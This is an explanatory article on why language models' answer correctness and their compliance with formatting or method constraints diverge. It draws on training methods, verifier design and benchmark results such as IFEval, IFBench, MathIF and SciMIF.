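# Why language models can answer correctly and still disobey instructions, and the reverse

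## Correct answers, obeyed instructions, and how models are trained for each

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. People mostly use one by typing a prompt and reading the response. The prompt often includes both a task and conditions on the answer, such as a word limit or a file format. A model can do the task correctly and still break a condition, or the reverse. A human reader may not mind if an answer exceeds the word limit, but software that requires a particular format can fail because of a single stray character.

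### One prompt, four responses

Suppose the prompt reads: "A box holds 12 pencils. Mia buys 7 boxes and gives away 15 pencils. How many does she have left? Use no commas. Answer in exactly three bullet points." The right number is 69. A correct and compliant response would be:

> * Seven boxes hold 84 pencils.
> * Mia gives away 15 of them.
> * She has 69 left.

A correct but non-compliant one:

> Seven boxes hold 84 pencils, so after giving away 15, Mia has 69 left.

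A wrong but compliant one:

> * Seven boxes hold 74 pencils.
> * Mia gives away 15 of them.
> * She has 59 left.

And one that is wrong and non-compliant:

> Seven boxes hold 74 pencils, so after giving away 15, Mia has 59 left.

The pencil question is the *request*, the part of the prompt that states the task or question. The comma ban and the three bullet points are *constraints*, conditions on how the response looks or how the model produces it. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) divides user inputs in the same way. *Correctness* is whether the answer to the request is right, regardless of the constraints, so 69 is correct even in a sentence full of commas. *Compliance* is whether the response satisfies the stated constraints, whatever the answer, so the bullet list that ends in 59 complies fully. *Joint success*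 means one response is both correct and compliant.

A *verifier* is a program that checks a response and returns pass or fail, or a score. To check correctness, it could compare the last number in the response with 69. To check compliance, it could search for commas and count the lines that start with a bullet marker. Neither check depends on the other's result.

The two constraints in the example come from real use in research. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, attached constraints like these to mathematics problems to build a benchmark named MathIF. They count an answer as correct if it exactly matches the reference answer, regardless of the constraints, and they score compliance in two ways. With $n$ constraints, and $I(C_i)$ equal to 1 when the response satisfies constraint $i$ and 0 otherwise,

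$$\text{hard accuracy} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} I(C_i), \qquad \text{soft accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(C_i).$$

A response to the pencil prompt that has no commas but only two bullet points gets a hard accuracy of 0 and a soft accuracy of one half. Neither score is enough to calculate how often a model is both correct and compliant, even when the correctness rate is also known. A model that is correct on 70% of prompts and compliant on 50% could be both on anywhere from 20% to 50% of them.

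The definitions are less clear in two cases. Many requests, like one for a recipe, have no single right answer, so researchers rate the quality of the response instead; Yoon and colleagues have other language models grade it from 1 to 10. Other instructions change which answer is right. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, told models to return twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. For the problem about Mia's pencils, the requested output would be 138, and 69 would suggest that the model had ignored the instruction. Correctness and compliance are hard to separate here, so it matters which answer a study scores against.

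### Form, content, method and procedure

Constraints on *form* govern surface features of the text, such as length, punctuation, capital letters and the number of bullet points. Constraints on *content* govern what the text mentions or leaves out, such as a required keyword. Constraints on *method* govern how the model reaches the answer. For example, the pencil prompt could require the model to add 12 seven times and never multiply. Constraints on *procedure* set the steps and their order, such as repeating the request before answering it or, for a model that works on software, running the tests before changing a file.

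Form is the easiest for a program to check, because everything it needs is in the final text. Some content is also easy to check, such as whether a keyword appears, but a program has no good test for "write with a funny tone". *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) gives this as an example of an instruction with no clear standard. The benchmark FollowBench covers constraints on content, situation, style, format and example, and relies on a strong language model as judge. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses FollowBench to test instructions that code cannot verify. Method and procedure are harder still to check, because the final text may show no trace of either, in which case the checker needs the model's working or a log of its actions.

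This skews the evidence on compliance, since most of the numbers concern form and simple content. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) concede that using only checkable constraints can make them unnatural or contrived.

### How a model writes a response

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers, passes these lists through a stack of layers, and ends with a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. A function named softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

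$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

The surrounding program picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again. It repeats this until the response ends. For multiple-choice questions, Farajidizaji and Raina instead compare the scores of the tokens A, B, C and D at the first position and take the highest-scoring token as the model's answer, without generating a response.

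*Attention* is the operation a transformer uses to draw on earlier tokens when computing the next one. It gives each earlier token a weight, with the weights summing to one, and mixes information from those tokens in proportion. Each layer runs many such operations in parallel. When the model has just written "Seven boxes hold 84 pencils", the comma ban affects what follows only if the tokens that state the ban, or something the network computed from them, lower the comma's score. An ordinary transformer has no separate component that stores the rules and blocks tokens that break them, and it cannot delete a comma it has already written.

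A *chain of thought* is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. For the pencil prompt, it might work out 7 × 12 = 84 and then 84 − 15 = 69, and perhaps note the two constraints. A *reasoning model* is trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), letting models generate intermediate steps brought particularly large gains on complex tasks in mathematics, software engineering and science. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report that responses sampled from their reasoning models during reinforcement learning averaged more than 10,000 tokens. Responses that long can put a lot of text between a constraint in the prompt and the answer it governs.

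### What each training stage imitates or rewards

Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example of model training because its developers published the data and code for every stage.

In *pretraining*, the first stage, the network reads a huge body of text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3, and learns to predict each next token. It learns to imitate text in general, and nothing in the objective refers to a user's instructions. Verma (2026) gives the standard example in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. When asked for the capital of France, a freshly pretrained model may reply with more quiz questions, because one quiz question usually follows another in its training text.

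*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses. For a prompt $x$ and an example response $y$ with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, it minimises

$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which pushes up the probability of each token in the example given everything before it. Correctness and compliance both come in here, provided the examples have them. The formula has no term for either, though. In one of Verma's runs, 313 training steps raised the share of tokens that the model predicted correctly from 75.4% to 93.3%, and that share measures agreement with the demonstrations. A wrong digit and a forbidden comma are each one mismatched token.

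*Preference training* uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and shifts the model's probability towards the better one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common version. What the model learns depends on how developers build the pairs. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues chose pairs that differ in the quality of their reasoning. In one of their experiments, Pyatkin and colleagues paired a response that satisfied every constraint with one that broke at least one.

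The last stage is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). The model samples responses, a verifier scores them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. Formally, it maximises the expected reward $\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]$ over prompts $x$ and the model's own responses $y$. In the widespread variant that Olmo 3 builds on, the model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and each response gets an *advantage*, its reward minus the group's average:

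$$A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G).$$

Training raises the probability of tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in responses with a negative advantage. Some versions also divide the advantage by the spread of the group's rewards. If the group consists of the four pencil responses, the result depends entirely on which verifier scores them.

| Response | Reward, answer verifier | Advantage | Reward, constraint verifier | Advantage |
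|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, compliant | 1 | +0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Correct, non-compliant | 1 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, compliant | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Wrong, non-compliant | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

Training with the answer verifier reinforces the correct sentence with its two commas as strongly as the correct bullet list. Training with the constraint verifier reinforces the bullet list that ends in 59. A verifier that required both a correct answer and an obeyed constraint would give a positive advantage only to the first response. This example has one response of each kind, but a real group can have any mix. If all the responses in a group are correct, the answer verifier gives each an advantage of zero, and the model learns nothing from that prompt, even if some responses contain commas.

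### Separate data, separate verifiers

Published training recipes mostly reward correctness on one set of prompts and compliance on another, though developers could in principle reward both together. The reinforcement-learning data for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 contains 30,186 mathematics prompts from five datasets and the same number of instruction-following prompts from a sixth. The mathematics verifier tidies the answer, compares it with a reference, and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The instruction-following verifier runs a set of functions on the response and returns 1 only if the response satisfies every constraint.

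In *Apriel-Reasoner*, Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) train one model on five domains at once and keep the same division. They reward mathematics for an exact match of the final answer, and instruction following by the fraction of constraints satisfied. A response to the pencil prompt that has two bullet points and no commas would therefore get half a point under their rule and nothing under Olmo 3's. They tried several training mixtures and used validation scores to choose one with 40% mathematics and 10% instruction following.

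The most useful way to study the gap is to train the same starting model once with each verifier. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) does this and calls the two methods *Math-RLVR* and *IF-RLVR*. In Math-RLVR, the verifier checks only the final mathematical answer, here on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. In IF-RLVR, it checks only the constraints, here of 29 types. The math verifier does enforce one formatting rule, because it extracts the answer from a box that the model has to draw around it, so a correct answer outside the box may receive no reward. The constraint verifier can pass a response that never answers the request.

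### How compliance came to be measured by program

Before 2023, researchers mostly checked whether a model had followed an instruction by asking people, which was slow and costly, or by using another language model, which could be wrong. Zhou and colleagues limited the problem to instructions that a short program can check. Their benchmark, IFEval, has 541 prompts, each with one or more instructions drawn from 25 types, including the comma ban and the fixed number of bullet points.

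IFEval reports the share of instructions that a model follows and the share of prompts on which it follows every instruction, each under a strict and a loose check. The strict check tests the response as written. The loose check also tests versions with bold and italic markers, the first line or the last line removed, in every combination, and passes the response if any version passes. It therefore passes a response that ends with the required phrase but sets it in bold. It can also wrongly pass a response that exceeds its word limit, if removing the first line brings it under the limit. On the strict check, GPT-4, the stronger of the two models in the original test, followed 83.6% of instructions and followed every instruction on 76.9% of prompts.

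Those figures are now out of date, and IFEval is largely no longer useful for telling strong models apart. Pyatkin and colleagues noted that by mid-2025, models with as few as 2 billion parameters were scoring above 80%. They suspected that developers had trained on IFEval's 25 constraint types, and they built a successor, IFBench, with 58 new ones. Its 300 prompts add these constraints to requests from real chatbot users that were withheld from earlier data releases. One constraint requires twice as many declarative sentences as questions. Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B, both leading models at the time, scored below 50% on IFBench.

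Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting to the old list. The comparison alone can't establish that, because they also chose the new constraints to be challenging, and a harder test lowers scores with or without overfitting. Their training runs are better evidence, because adding more of IFEval's constraint types to the training data raised scores on IFEval but made less difference on IFBench. Scores on IFBench have since risen. Ettinger and colleagues report 68.1% for their strongest model in late 2025, compared with 93.8% on IFEval.

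IFBench is still widely used. Yoon and colleagues note that Artificial Analysis, a prominent model-testing firm, bases its instruction-following score only on IFBench's constraint checks. Like IFEval, IFBench measures compliance but not correctness.

### Why the two come apart, and whether they must

Language models often answer correctly while disobeying instructions, and they also obey instructions while answering incorrectly. One group of explanations attributes this to the rewards used in training. On this view, if no verifier checks for both correctness and obedience, training isn't particularly likely to produce both, and a better verifier should fix most of the problem. Another group attributes it to how transformers process and generate text, since the constraint can appear long before the answer and the model can't revise a token after writing it. Those difficulties would remain,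 at least in part, under any reward.

Correctness and compliance may also be *partly orthogonal*, meaning that improving one does little or nothing to improve the other, even though they can share causes. A model that misreads the whole pencil prompt will probably fail at both, but there is no obvious reason why getting better at multiplication would make a model use fewer commas.

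## How independent correctness and compliance are in the data

The claim that correctness and compliance are partly independent can mean several things. For single responses, it means that knowing a response is correct doesn't help much in predicting whether it complies. For models, it means that the best problem solvers aren't reliably the best at obeying constraints. For training, it means that developers can improve either correctness or compliance without much affecting the other.

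One of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose every new model is better than the last at both mathematics and obeying constraints. The two scores would be strongly correlated across models, but within any one model's output, correct responses might still be no more compliant than wrong ones. Neither fact would show how training on mathematics alone affects compliance. Testing that requires training experiments, while benchmark results can be used to test the claims about responses and models.

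### The MathIF benchmark

To test single responses, researchers need problems with known answers and constraints that a program can check. Fu and colleagues' benchmark, MathIF, has 420 such prompts. They took 90 problems from each of four collections, which range from primary-school word problems (GSM8K) to olympiad questions, and added all 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition.

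The 15 types of constraint cover length, wording, format, and how the response must begin or end. A third of the prompts have one constraint, a third have two, and a third have three. To make the combinations, Fu and colleagues listed every pair and triple, removed incompatible ones by hand, and sampled 30 pairs and 15 triples from the rest. They also checked by hand that no constraint contradicted its math problem.

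The evaluation covered 23 open reasoning models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The best, Qwen3-14B, satisfied every constraint on 50.71% of prompts, and only five others exceeded 40%. The table gives a selection of the results, in percent.

| Model | Every constraint satisfied | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 50.71 | 64.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.05 | 58.57 |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.81 | 70.00 |
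| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 41.43 | 54.05 |
| QwQ-32B | 40.24 | 68.81 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 15.47 | 67.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 9.05 | 37.14 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 7.62 | 44.29 |

Model size is a poor guide to compliance here, since a model with 4 billion parameters obeyed constraints better than one with 70 billion. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B shows the clearest gap between accuracy and compliance. It was the third most accurate of the 23 models and the sixth worst at obeying constraints. All of these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so their scores are out of date, but the relationship between accuracy and compliance is still informative.

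### Why rare joint success doesn't show a trade-off

Fu and colleagues sorted responses from four of the models by whether they were correct and whether they satisfied every constraint. Few responses met both criteria. Correct responses that broke at least one constraint were more common, and so were wrong responses that satisfied every constraint. The researchers concluded that models frequently sacrifice one objective to achieve the other.

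This doesn't follow, because low success rates produce the same pattern without any sacrifice. Qwen3-0.6B, one of the four, was correct on 32.14% of prompts and fully compliant on 27.86%. If the two outcomes were completely independent, its responses would divide like this:

| | Compliant | Non-compliant |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9.0% | 23.2% |
| Wrong | 18.9% | 49.0% |

Responses that are both correct and compliant are the smallest group here, but that can happen even if correctness and compliance are independent. Under independence, these responses will be rarer than correct, non-compliant ones whenever compliance is below 50%, and rarer than wrong, compliant ones whenever correctness is below 50%. Three of the four models were below 50% on both. The fourth, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, was correct on 51.90% of prompts and compliant on 13.57%, so independence would make 7.0% of its responses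 correct and compliant and 6.5% wrong but compliant, nearly a tie. The group sizes therefore give at most a slight sign, in one model, that correctness and compliance compete.

### Multiplying the two rates

A better test is to compare how often responses are both correct and compliant with how often they would be if the two outcomes were independent. Let $c$ be the share of responses that are correct, $f$ the share that are compliant and $j$ the share that are both. If the outcomes are independent, then $j = c \times f$. If correct responses comply less often than incorrect ones, $j$ will be lower than this product, and if they comply more often, it will be higher.

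*Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* reports all three numbers for Qwen3-8B-Base and for the versions of it trained with Math-RLVR and IF-RLVR. The researchers tested each model on MathIF and a second benchmark, ReasonIF. Each ReasonIF problem has one constraint, which applies to the reasoning text rather than the final answer, such as reasoning entirely in capital letters or without commas. On each benchmark, the researchers sampled 16 responses to each of 290 prompts, for a total of 4,640 responses per model.

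The last column of the table below is the coefficient $\varphi$, a standard measure of correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes:

$$\varphi = \frac{j - cf}{\sqrt{c(1-c)\,f(1-f)}}.$$

$\varphi$ is 0 when correctness and compliance are independent, positive when they tend to occur together, and negative when they tend to exclude each other. When $c$ and $f$ are about equally far from one half, $\varphi$ is roughly the share of compliant responses that are correct minus the share of non-compliant responses that are correct.

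| Benchmark and model | Correct | Compliant | Product | Both, as measured | $\varphi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathIF, before RLVR | 0.359 | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.094 | +0.02 |
| MathIF, after Math-RLVR | 0.472 | 0.253 | 0.119 | 0.118 | −0.01 |
| MathIF, after IF-RLVR | 0.377 | 0.431 | 0.162 | 0.148 | −0.06 |
| ReasonIF, before RLVR | 0.467 | 0.239 | 0.112 | 0.109 | −0.01 |
| ReasonIF, after Math-RLVR | 0.522 | 0.235 | 0.123 | 0.126 | +0.02 |
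| ReasonIF, after IF-RLVR | 0.438 | 0.391 | 0.171 | 0.171 | 0.00 |

In five of the six rows, the product of the correctness and compliance rates is within half a percentage point of the measured joint success rate. The exception is MathIF after IF-RLVR, where independence would give about 754 joint successes and the model had about 687. In that row, 34% of the compliant responses were correct, compared with 40% of the non-compliant ones. Obeying constraints could be making the model less accurate. But the 16 responses to each prompt aren't independent of each other, the researchers ran each kind of training only once, and they don't claim statistical significance.

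Multiplying the two rates also explains most of a result that the paper presents as a limit of both training methods. Math-RLVR raised correctness on MathIF by 11.3 points, but joint success by only 2.4. Only about a quarter of the responses complied, so joint success would have risen by about 3 points if correctness and compliance were independent. IF-RLVR raised compliance by 18.1 points and joint success by 5.5, compared with about 7 under independence. The remaining difference of a point or two might be due to competition between correctness and compliance.

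The table covers only one model family and only 290 of the 420 MathIF prompts. The researchers dropped, among others, problems whose answer is an expression rather than a number, because their scoring program couldn't reliably recognise equivalent expressions.

### What pooled results can hide

Correctness and compliance can be nearly independent across a whole benchmark and still affect each other within a given problem, because two opposite effects could cancel out. Hard problems may make a model more likely both to answer incorrectly and to violate the constraint, which would create a positive correlation between correctness and compliance. Within each problem, however, a model that puts more effort into one may do worse on the other, and this would offset that correlation.

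An invented example shows how complete the cancellation can be. Suppose half of the problems are easy and half are hard.

| | Correct | Compliant | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Hard problems | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| All problems | 50% | 40% | 20% |

On the easy problems, independence would give 48% joint success, but the actual figure is 40%, the lowest that the two rates allow. On the hard problems, independence would give 4%, but the actual figure is 0%. Within each group, correctness and compliance therefore occur together as rarely as their rates allow. Yet over all problems, joint success is 20%, exactly the product of the overall rates of 50% and 40%, so the two look independent.

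In general, the gap between joint success and the product has two parts:

$$j - cf = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\,j_x - c_x f_x\,\big]}_{\text{within problems}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_x(c_x, f_x)}_{\text{between problems}}.$$

Here $c_x$, $f_x$ and $j_x$ are the three rates on prompt $x$. One can estimate them by sampling many responses to $x$. The within-problem part is negative if correct responses to the same prompt tend to comply less often than incorrect ones. The between-problem part is positive if the prompts that lower correctness also lower compliance.

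There is good evidence that difficulty lowers compliance in many models. In Fu and colleagues' results, Qwen3-32B satisfied every constraint on 73.33% of the GSM8K prompts and 18.33% of the AIME prompts. Qwen3-14B did so on 71.11% and 20.00%. The number of constraints can't explain the difference, because each source has equal shares of prompts with one, two and three constraints. A $\varphi$ of zero over the whole benchmark for a model like these would suggest that correctness and compliance compete within problems.

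Other models show no such decline. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B satisfied every constraint on 15.56% of the GSM8K prompts and 18.33% of the AIME prompts, and OlympicCoder-32B did so on 36.67% and 38.33%. Open-Reasoner-Zero was trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, as were the Math-RLVR and IF-RLVR versions of Qwen3-8B-Base. If those versions also show no decline, the between-problem part is small and the near-zero values of $\varphi$ may be genuine. The published averages fit either reading. The 16 responses per prompt would be enough to estimate the two parts separately, but the paper reports only the totals.

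The constraints can have the same effect as difficulty. A model that writes poor Thai will probably break a rule to answer only in Thai, and will probably reason worse when it obeys. Mixing such prompts with ones that ban commas would add to the between-problem part.

### When the constraint belongs to the method

MathIF constrains only the text of the response, not how the model solves the problem. Constraints on the method might relate to correctness differently. A model that has to state its assumptions and check units might catch a mistake while doing so, as a student may. Two benchmarks of scientific problems come closest to testing this.

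*SciIF* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 334 university-level problems in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics, each with one or more constraints from a list of ten. Some constraints concern the conditions under which the solution holds, such as assumptions and boundary conditions. Others concern terms and symbols, and two require a numerical or experimental method. A response passes only if it shows explicit evidence tied to the problem. A response that gives the right number but leaves out a required one-line check of the units fails. A program checks what it can, and for the rest, two language models must agree that the response passes.

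Strong models answered more than 80% of the problems correctly. But on the 274 problems with several constraints, the best model satisfied every constraint only 29.6% of the time. Su and colleagues describe the relationship as asymmetric because compliant answers are typically correct, but correct answers are often non-compliant.

These rates would produce that asymmetry even if the two outcomes were independent. A model that is correct on 80% of all problems would then be correct on 80% of those where it complies. If it complies on 30% of all problems, it would break a constraint in 70% of its correct answers. Showing that following the method helps would require compliant responses to be correct more often than non-compliant ones, not just to have a high rate of correctness.

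A training run in the same paper is more informative, though small. Su and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 910 problems, then used reinforcement learning to reward explicit evidence for each constraint. The second stage raised full compliance from 3.1% to 7.0% and correctness from 30.2% to 31.7%, or about five more of the 334 problems. These results give little sign that learning to write out the checks made the answers much better, although the model still failed to write them out most of the time.

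SciIF's compliance scores also depend heavily on the judges. Before Su and colleagues wrote exact thresholds into the judging prompt, one judge gave a pass rate of 68.7% and the other 88.0%. Afterwards, the rates were 79.1% and 81.4%. With rules this strict, the scores partly measure how much of its working a model shows.

*SciMIF* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares correctness and compliance directly, which SciIF's headline rates don't allow. Its 2,527 prompts, some with images, cover chemistry, geography, biology, materials science and physics. The prompts add two kinds of constraint to existing scientific problems. Scientific constraints include using a named law or following set steps of analysis. General constraints include writing in lower case or returning a particular file format. A separate model judged whether each answer was scientifically correct and was told to ignore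 broken constraints unless they changed the meaning.

No model was both correct and fully compliant on as many as 30% of the prompts. About 20% of responses were correct but broke at least one constraint, and for several models more than 30% were wrong but fully compliant. Shen and colleagues also calculated $\varphi$ for six models:

| Model | $\varphi$ |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.207 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.155 |
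| InternVL3.5-14B | 0.146 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.067 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.008 |

All six values are positive, and all except the last are statistically significant after correcting for six tests. Shen and colleagues call the two capabilities weakly coupled, which is fair for most of the models. But a $\varphi$ of 0.2 isn't negligible, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 was correct roughly 20 percentage points more often when it complied than when it didn't. The largest positive value on MathIF and ReasonIF was 0.02.

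Correctness and compliance therefore go together more on SciMIF than on MathIF. The constraints on method may be the reason, but there are at least two other possible explanations. One is that some subjects are harder than others. GPT-5.2 satisfied every constraint on 78.07% of the materials science prompts but on only 46.33% of the chemistry prompts. If it also gets more chemistry answers wrong, pooling the subjects will produce a positive $\varphi$ even if correctness and compliance are unrelated within each problem.

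The other explanation is that some of the constraints overlap with the request. Ninety of the chemistry prompts involve designing a molecule with a given number of atoms, bonds or functional groups. The benchmark also counts that requirement as a constraint, so a response with the wrong number is both incorrect and non-compliant. Constraints that require valid chemical names or a choice from the listed options can overlap with correctness in the same way.

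The results for individual constraints also suggest that constraints on method account for little of the correlation. GPT-5.2 satisfied 95.91% of the constraints that required a named formula, law or approach, but only 51.30% of those on upper and lower case. If a model obeys a constraint 96% of the time and is correct 40% of the time, $\varphi$ can't exceed 0.17 even if every correct response complies, because most incorrect responses comply too.

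One of Shen and colleagues' examples asks for the range of an electrical resistance $R$ that keeps a metal rod from moving in a magnetic field. The model had to solve the problem step by step from physical principles, put the answer in a set position and write everything in lower case. It worked through the physics correctly and put the answer in the right place, but it broke the lower-case rule by writing symbols such as $R$, $E$ and $B$ as capitals. Following the rule fully would have made $R$ indistinguishable from $r$, which the question already uses for the battery's internal resistance.

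It is therefore still unclear whether dependence is stronger for constraints on method. SciMIF's positive correlations fit the idea, but Shen and colleagues calculated them over all constraints together. A cleaner test would be to write two versions of each problem in a set, one with a constraint on method and one with a constraint on form, and compare $\varphi$ between the versions. The same question arises for agents that use tools, where a required procedure is a series of actions.

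### Comparing models with each other

Among the 23 models that Fu and colleagues tested, the better problem solvers were usually also better at obeying constraints. The correlation between full compliance and correctness is 0.65, and it rises to 0.77 when correctness is measured on the same problems without constraints. These correlations fit poorly with their statement that models that reason more effectively often struggle to comply, although some do, such as Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B.

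Much of that correlation may reflect the difference between weak and strong models. Among the seven models with at least 32 billion parameters, compliance has a correlation of −0.17 with correctness on the constrained prompts and 0.61 with correctness on the unconstrained problems. Seven models are too few to tell which figure is more reliable, and several of them derive from a common model.

Larger studies use *factor analysis*, a method for finding out whether a few hidden quantities can account for many correlated scores. In the simplest case there is one hidden quantity, or factor. If $z_{ij}$ is model $i$'s score on benchmark $j$, rescaled so that every benchmark has the same average and spread, then

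$$z_{ij} = \lambda_j g_i + u_{ij}.$$

The factor $g_i$ is the model's general level. The *loading* $\lambda_j$ is how strongly benchmark $j$ reflects that level, and $u_{ij}$ is whatever the general level doesn't explain. The analysis looks for the loadings that best reproduce the correlations between benchmarks. With a single factor, the correlation between two benchmarks should be the product of their loadings.

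Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, applied factor analysis to Artificial Analysis scores for 156 models on ten benchmarks. They chose the number of factors by parallel analysis, which compares the real data with random data of the same size. This gave one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

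IFBench is very probably one of the ten benchmarks, since the study's bibliography lists it along with nine other standard tests that Artificial Analysis runs. If so, its correlation with each of the others, such as those for mathematics or coding, should be at least about $0.76 \times 0.76 = 0.58$. The general factor would explain at least 58% of the differences between models on IFBench, leaving up to 42% for everything else, including any separate skill at obeying constraints.

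This is evidence against at least a strong form of orthogonality across models, since a model's score on a reasoning test is a useful guide to its score on a compliance test. But the two skills may be unrelated and still rise together, because models differ in size, age and training budget, and developers who can afford more training on mathematics can usually also afford more on instructions. A one-factor result also depends on which tests are included. Haznitrama and colleagues gave a smaller set of models a visual pattern-completion test adapted from one used on people, and the scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with the average of standard benchmarks.

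*AI Cartography* (2026), a study of more than 4,000 open models, also finds a general factor, along with further factors specific to particular benchmarks. Some development practices are associated with higher scores on IFEval and lower scores on a reasoning test. The two studies don't contradict each other, because overall quality can account for most of the variation between models even when a particular training choice moves compliance and reasoning in opposite directions.

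Neither study can isolate the effect of such a choice, because developers who differ on one choice usually differ on others too. The studies also can't show whether a given correct response is likely to comply, because the compliance and reasoning tests use different prompts.

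## Telling inability apart from disregard

A compliance score counts broken constraints but doesn't show why the model broke them. If an answer to the pencil problem contains a comma, the model may be unable to avoid commas, or it may be able to and have written one anyway. A model that can't count its own words lacks a skill, like one that can't multiply, but a model that could have complied and didn't needs a different explanation.

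### Four reasons for a broken constraint

A model told not to use commas may use them anyway for several reasons. It may not have *represented* the ban, meaning that nothing in its internal computation distinguishes a prompt with the ban from one without it. It may have represented the ban but not used it when choosing tokens. It may have been unable to follow the ban. Or it may have been able to, but followed a stronger habit, such as the usual way of punctuating a sentence.

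| Reason | What one would expect to observe |
|---|---|
| Did not represent the instruction | The model's internal state is the same with and without the instruction |
| Represented it but did not use it | The internal state differs, but the difference has little effect on the output |
| Could not carry it out | The model fails in every sample and under every wording, even on trivial requests |
| Could, but followed a habit | The model sometimes succeeds, and fails more where its usual response is more probable |

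The reasons overlap, since a strong habit can be what stops a represented instruction from having any effect.

Reading the failed responses can help distinguish inability from disregard. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), one constraint bans a letter of the alphabet. GPT-5.2 broke it 493 times, but 443 of those responses were refusals, in which the model called the task infeasible and used the banned letter while explaining why. DeepSeek V4 Pro broke it 628 times, with 566 genuine attempts and only three refusals. A verifier that searches for the letter counts both refusals and attempts as failures. Even a refusal doesn't prove inability, because the model may be wrong about what it can do.

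### Asking for the wrong answer on purpose

Farajidizaji and Raina looked for disregard by giving a model the same item twice, once with a normal instruction and once with a conflicting one. The conflicting instruction was to choose a wrong option for multiple-choice questions, to give the opposite sentiment for texts with a positive or negative sentiment, and to return twice the answer for arithmetic problems. They used three datasets for each task and three wordings of each instruction.

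Let $y$ be the right answer to the original item, $\hat{y}^{n}$ the model's answer under the normal instruction and $\hat{y}^{c}$ its answer under the conflicting one. The failure rate is

$$\text{IFFR} = P(\hat{y}^{c} = y \mid \hat{y}^{n} = y) = \frac{|\{\hat{y}^{n} = y\} \cap \{\hat{y}^{c} = y\}|}{|\{\hat{y}^{n} = y\}|}.$$

If a model answers 80 items correctly under the normal instruction and gives the same answer to 60 of them under the conflicting one, its failure rate is 75%. This rate excludes items the model got wrong the first time, because a model that can't find the right option will often pick a wrong one even when it isn't following the conflicting instruction.

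The models were five sizes of Qwen3.5, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The table gives failure rates for five of the nine datasets, in percent, averaged over the three wordings.

| Dataset | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-Middle (reading comprehension) | 95.72 | 97.97 | 80.74 | 25.09 | 4.15 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 79.75 | 92.06 | 36.06 | 20.06 | 0.53 |
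| FinancialPhraseBank (sentiment) | 97.67 | 94.06 | 32.54 | 57.29 | 2.38 |
| Calc-asdiv-a (arithmetic) | 60.14 | 24.18 | 29.73 | 6.31 | 1.41 |
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 60.69 | 21.51 | 19.91 | 5.19 | 17.73 |

The 2B model almost completely disregarded the instruction to answer incorrectly. On RACE-Middle, it chose the right option 81.11% of the time when told to answer correctly and 80.62% of the time when told to answer incorrectly. The 27B model's figures were 95.01% and 4.25%. Rates in between need careful interpretation, because a model told to answer incorrectly that chose at random among the four options would still pick the right one, and so fail, 25% of the time. The 9B model's failure rate on RACE-Middle was no lower than that.

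MultiArith is the exception to the improvement with model size. From 9B to 27B, normal accuracy rose from 78.33% to 97.04%, but the failure rate also rose, from 5.19% to 17.73%. The dataset has only 180 problems, so the higher rate is about 31 problems per wording, and it varied a lot between wordings. Neither of the other arithmetic datasets had a rise that large. The reversal is probably too small to support a theory, but it does show that a very accurate model can still give the plain answer when told to double it.

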